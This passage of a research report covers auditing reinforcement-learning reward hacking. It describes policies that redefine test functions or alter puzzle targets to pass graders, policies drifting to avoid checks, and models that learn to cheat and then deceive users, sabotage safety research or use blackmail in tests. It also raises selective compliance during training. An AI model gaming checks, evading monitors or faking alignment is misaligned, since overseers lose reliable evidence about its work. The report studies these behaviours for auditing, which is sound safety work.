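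Wang and colleagues checked each answer with probability p. An unchecked answer received the ordinary reward model's score. A checked answer received

gold score − F · max(0, excess − τ)

The excess is the reward model's score minus the gold score, τ is the amount of excess tolerated, and F sets the size of the penalty. If an answer has a reward model score of 2 and a gold score of 0.5, the excess is 1.5. With τ = 0.5, the answer's reward is −4.5 when F = 5 and −49.5 when F = 50.

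All three conditions kept p × F at 1, so rarer checks carried larger fines. Two Gemma 4 models then compared the policy's answers before and after reinforcement learning.

| Answers checked | F | How often the judges preferred the final policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.6% |
| 2%, at random | 50 | 67.2% |
| 5%, at random | 0 | 68.0% |
| 5%, at random | 20 | About 70.8% |
| 20%, at random | 5 | 71.4% |
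| 8.2%, where two reward models disagreed most | 20 | 73.1% |

Frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones, probably in part because a few very large penalties dominated individual training updates. The run with targeted checks, in the last row, gave the best result, but it used more checks than planned. Targeted checks were about as effective per check as random ones.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied programming tasks in which a policy can pass a basic test without solving the problem. In one set of tasks, the policy could define its own testing function, which the grader then ran. In another, from *Countdown-Code* (2026), it could change the target number in an arithmetic puzzle. They used a stricter test, which could catch these tricks, to represent a check too resource-intensive to run on every answer.

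The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), samples several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose four of 16 answers cheat and receive 3.5, while the other 12 fail and receive 0.5. The average is 1.25, so each cheating answer is 2.25 above it and becomes more likely. If the stricter test catches all four and gives them 0.5, every answer has the same reward and training changes nothing. If it gives them −2.5 instead, the average becomes −0.25 and each cheating answer is 2.25 below it, so training discourages cheating as strongly as it previously encouraged it.

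How the developer distributes the checks also matters. After GRPO's usual scaling, the only passing answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.75, compared with 0.56 for each passing answer when 12 pass. Undetected cheating is therefore reinforced most strongly in groups where few answers pass. Li and colleagues checked those groups first. Their runs on the programming problems lasted 40 steps and started with cheating in about 24% of answers.

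| Share of passing answers checked | How they chose the answers | Reward for a caught answer | Cheating in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 53.4% |
| 33% | Individual answers at random | −2.5 | 46% to 56% |
| 33% | Whole groups at random | −2.5 | 36% to 52% |
| 33% | Groups with the fewest passes first | −2.5 | Near 0 |
| 20% | Groups with the fewest passes first | −2.5 | 0.1% to 0.3% |
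| 10% | Groups with the fewest passes first | −2.5 | 40% to 45% |
| All | – | 0.5 | 1% to 21% |

A developer could therefore truthfully report that it checked a third of passing answers with a reliable test, while the policy still cheated in half of its answers. An auditor needs to know the checking rate, how answers were chosen for checking, and what reward the caught ones received. Li and colleagues also used a fixed sample taken before training to calculate whether the updates would, on balance, push the policy towards or away from cheating. In 33 of 39 runs, the calculation correctly predicted whether cheating would persist. An auditor could make the same calculation from a saved checkpoint without repeating the whole run.

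The two papers reach different conclusions about whether random checks are good enough. This may be because Wang and colleagues used penalties that grew with the size of the excess, or because Li and colleagues started from policies that already cheated often. Both teams used small models, with at most 4 billion parameters.

A trusted check also stops being independent evidence once its results affect training. A higher gold score might then mean that the policy has improved, or that it has learned the gold standard's weaknesses. Wang and colleagues used the Gemma models to judge the results of these runs because, they write, their gold reward was "no longer a neutral evaluator". The concern is realistic because one of their two gold models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had proved vulnerable in Reward Auditor's tests. Li and colleagues assume that their stricter test is reliable, and warn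 that training would push the policy towards any blind spots in such a test.

Policies may also learn to avoid the checks. When Wang and colleagues checked answers above a fixed level of disagreement between two reward models, 3.7% more answers than expected fell just below that level. However, the difference between this result and the result with random checking could have been due to chance.

Developers can also use an evaluator to decide when to stop training. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2 this way in each DPO run, so it would not have been a neutral judge of the finished model. The records should therefore list every evaluator that affected the rewards, the data or the choice of checkpoint, and the auditor should test the final policy with one that isn't on the list.

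### How existing values affect further training

What a model has already learned can change what it learns from a reward, even if the reward stays fixed. The main evidence comes from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to hack coding tasks also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, although the training had rewarded neither. They largely prevented these other behaviors by telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting.

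*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to pass them by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more willing to deceive users, cooperate with misuse, and use blackmail or false accusations in test scenarios. Models that received the inoculation prompt also cheated, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. However, Golechha and colleagues (2026) found no measurable benefit from the prompt in the models they tested.

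Jose and Stastny then tried to change the model's view of cheating before the coding training began. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model began to praise hacking, even when challenged, and judged its own cheating answers more favourably. But after the same coding training, it behaved worse than models not trained on the documents. On a combined measure of misconduct, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

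The coding tasks and rewards were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the model had learned earlier. The documents alone made the model do worse in the blackmail scenario, so some of the difference existed before the coding training. The difference remained when the researchers left that scenario out. They suspect that the documents strengthened the link the model already made between hacking and misconduct, but they didn't test this directly.

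In another experiment, a model trained on documents that linked hacking with consequentialist ethics (judging actions by their results) gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions after learning to cheat, as intended. Learning to cheat without those documents made no meaningful difference. Earlier training can therefore steer what a model learns later, but asking the model about its beliefs doesn't reliably show in which direction.

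These experiments used only one model and one set of tasks. *Countdown-Code* also notes that the large studies of reward hacking leave open whether reinforcement learning creates the behaviour or draws out something already present from earlier training.

A model might also protect its existing values by complying selectively during training. Outside training, too, models can take an interest in how they are scored. METR reported in August 2026 that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

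To investigate this loop, an auditor needs the checkpoint from before each stage of training, the data for that stage, and the prompts the model saw during it. The auditor needs the prompts because a developer may use an inoculation prompt only in training, so it would not appear in the reward code or the released assistant. With these records, the auditor can run the same stage from two different checkpoints and compare the resulting behaviour. Rerunning the stage from only the original checkpoint would reproduce the result without showing how much of it came from the model's earlier values.
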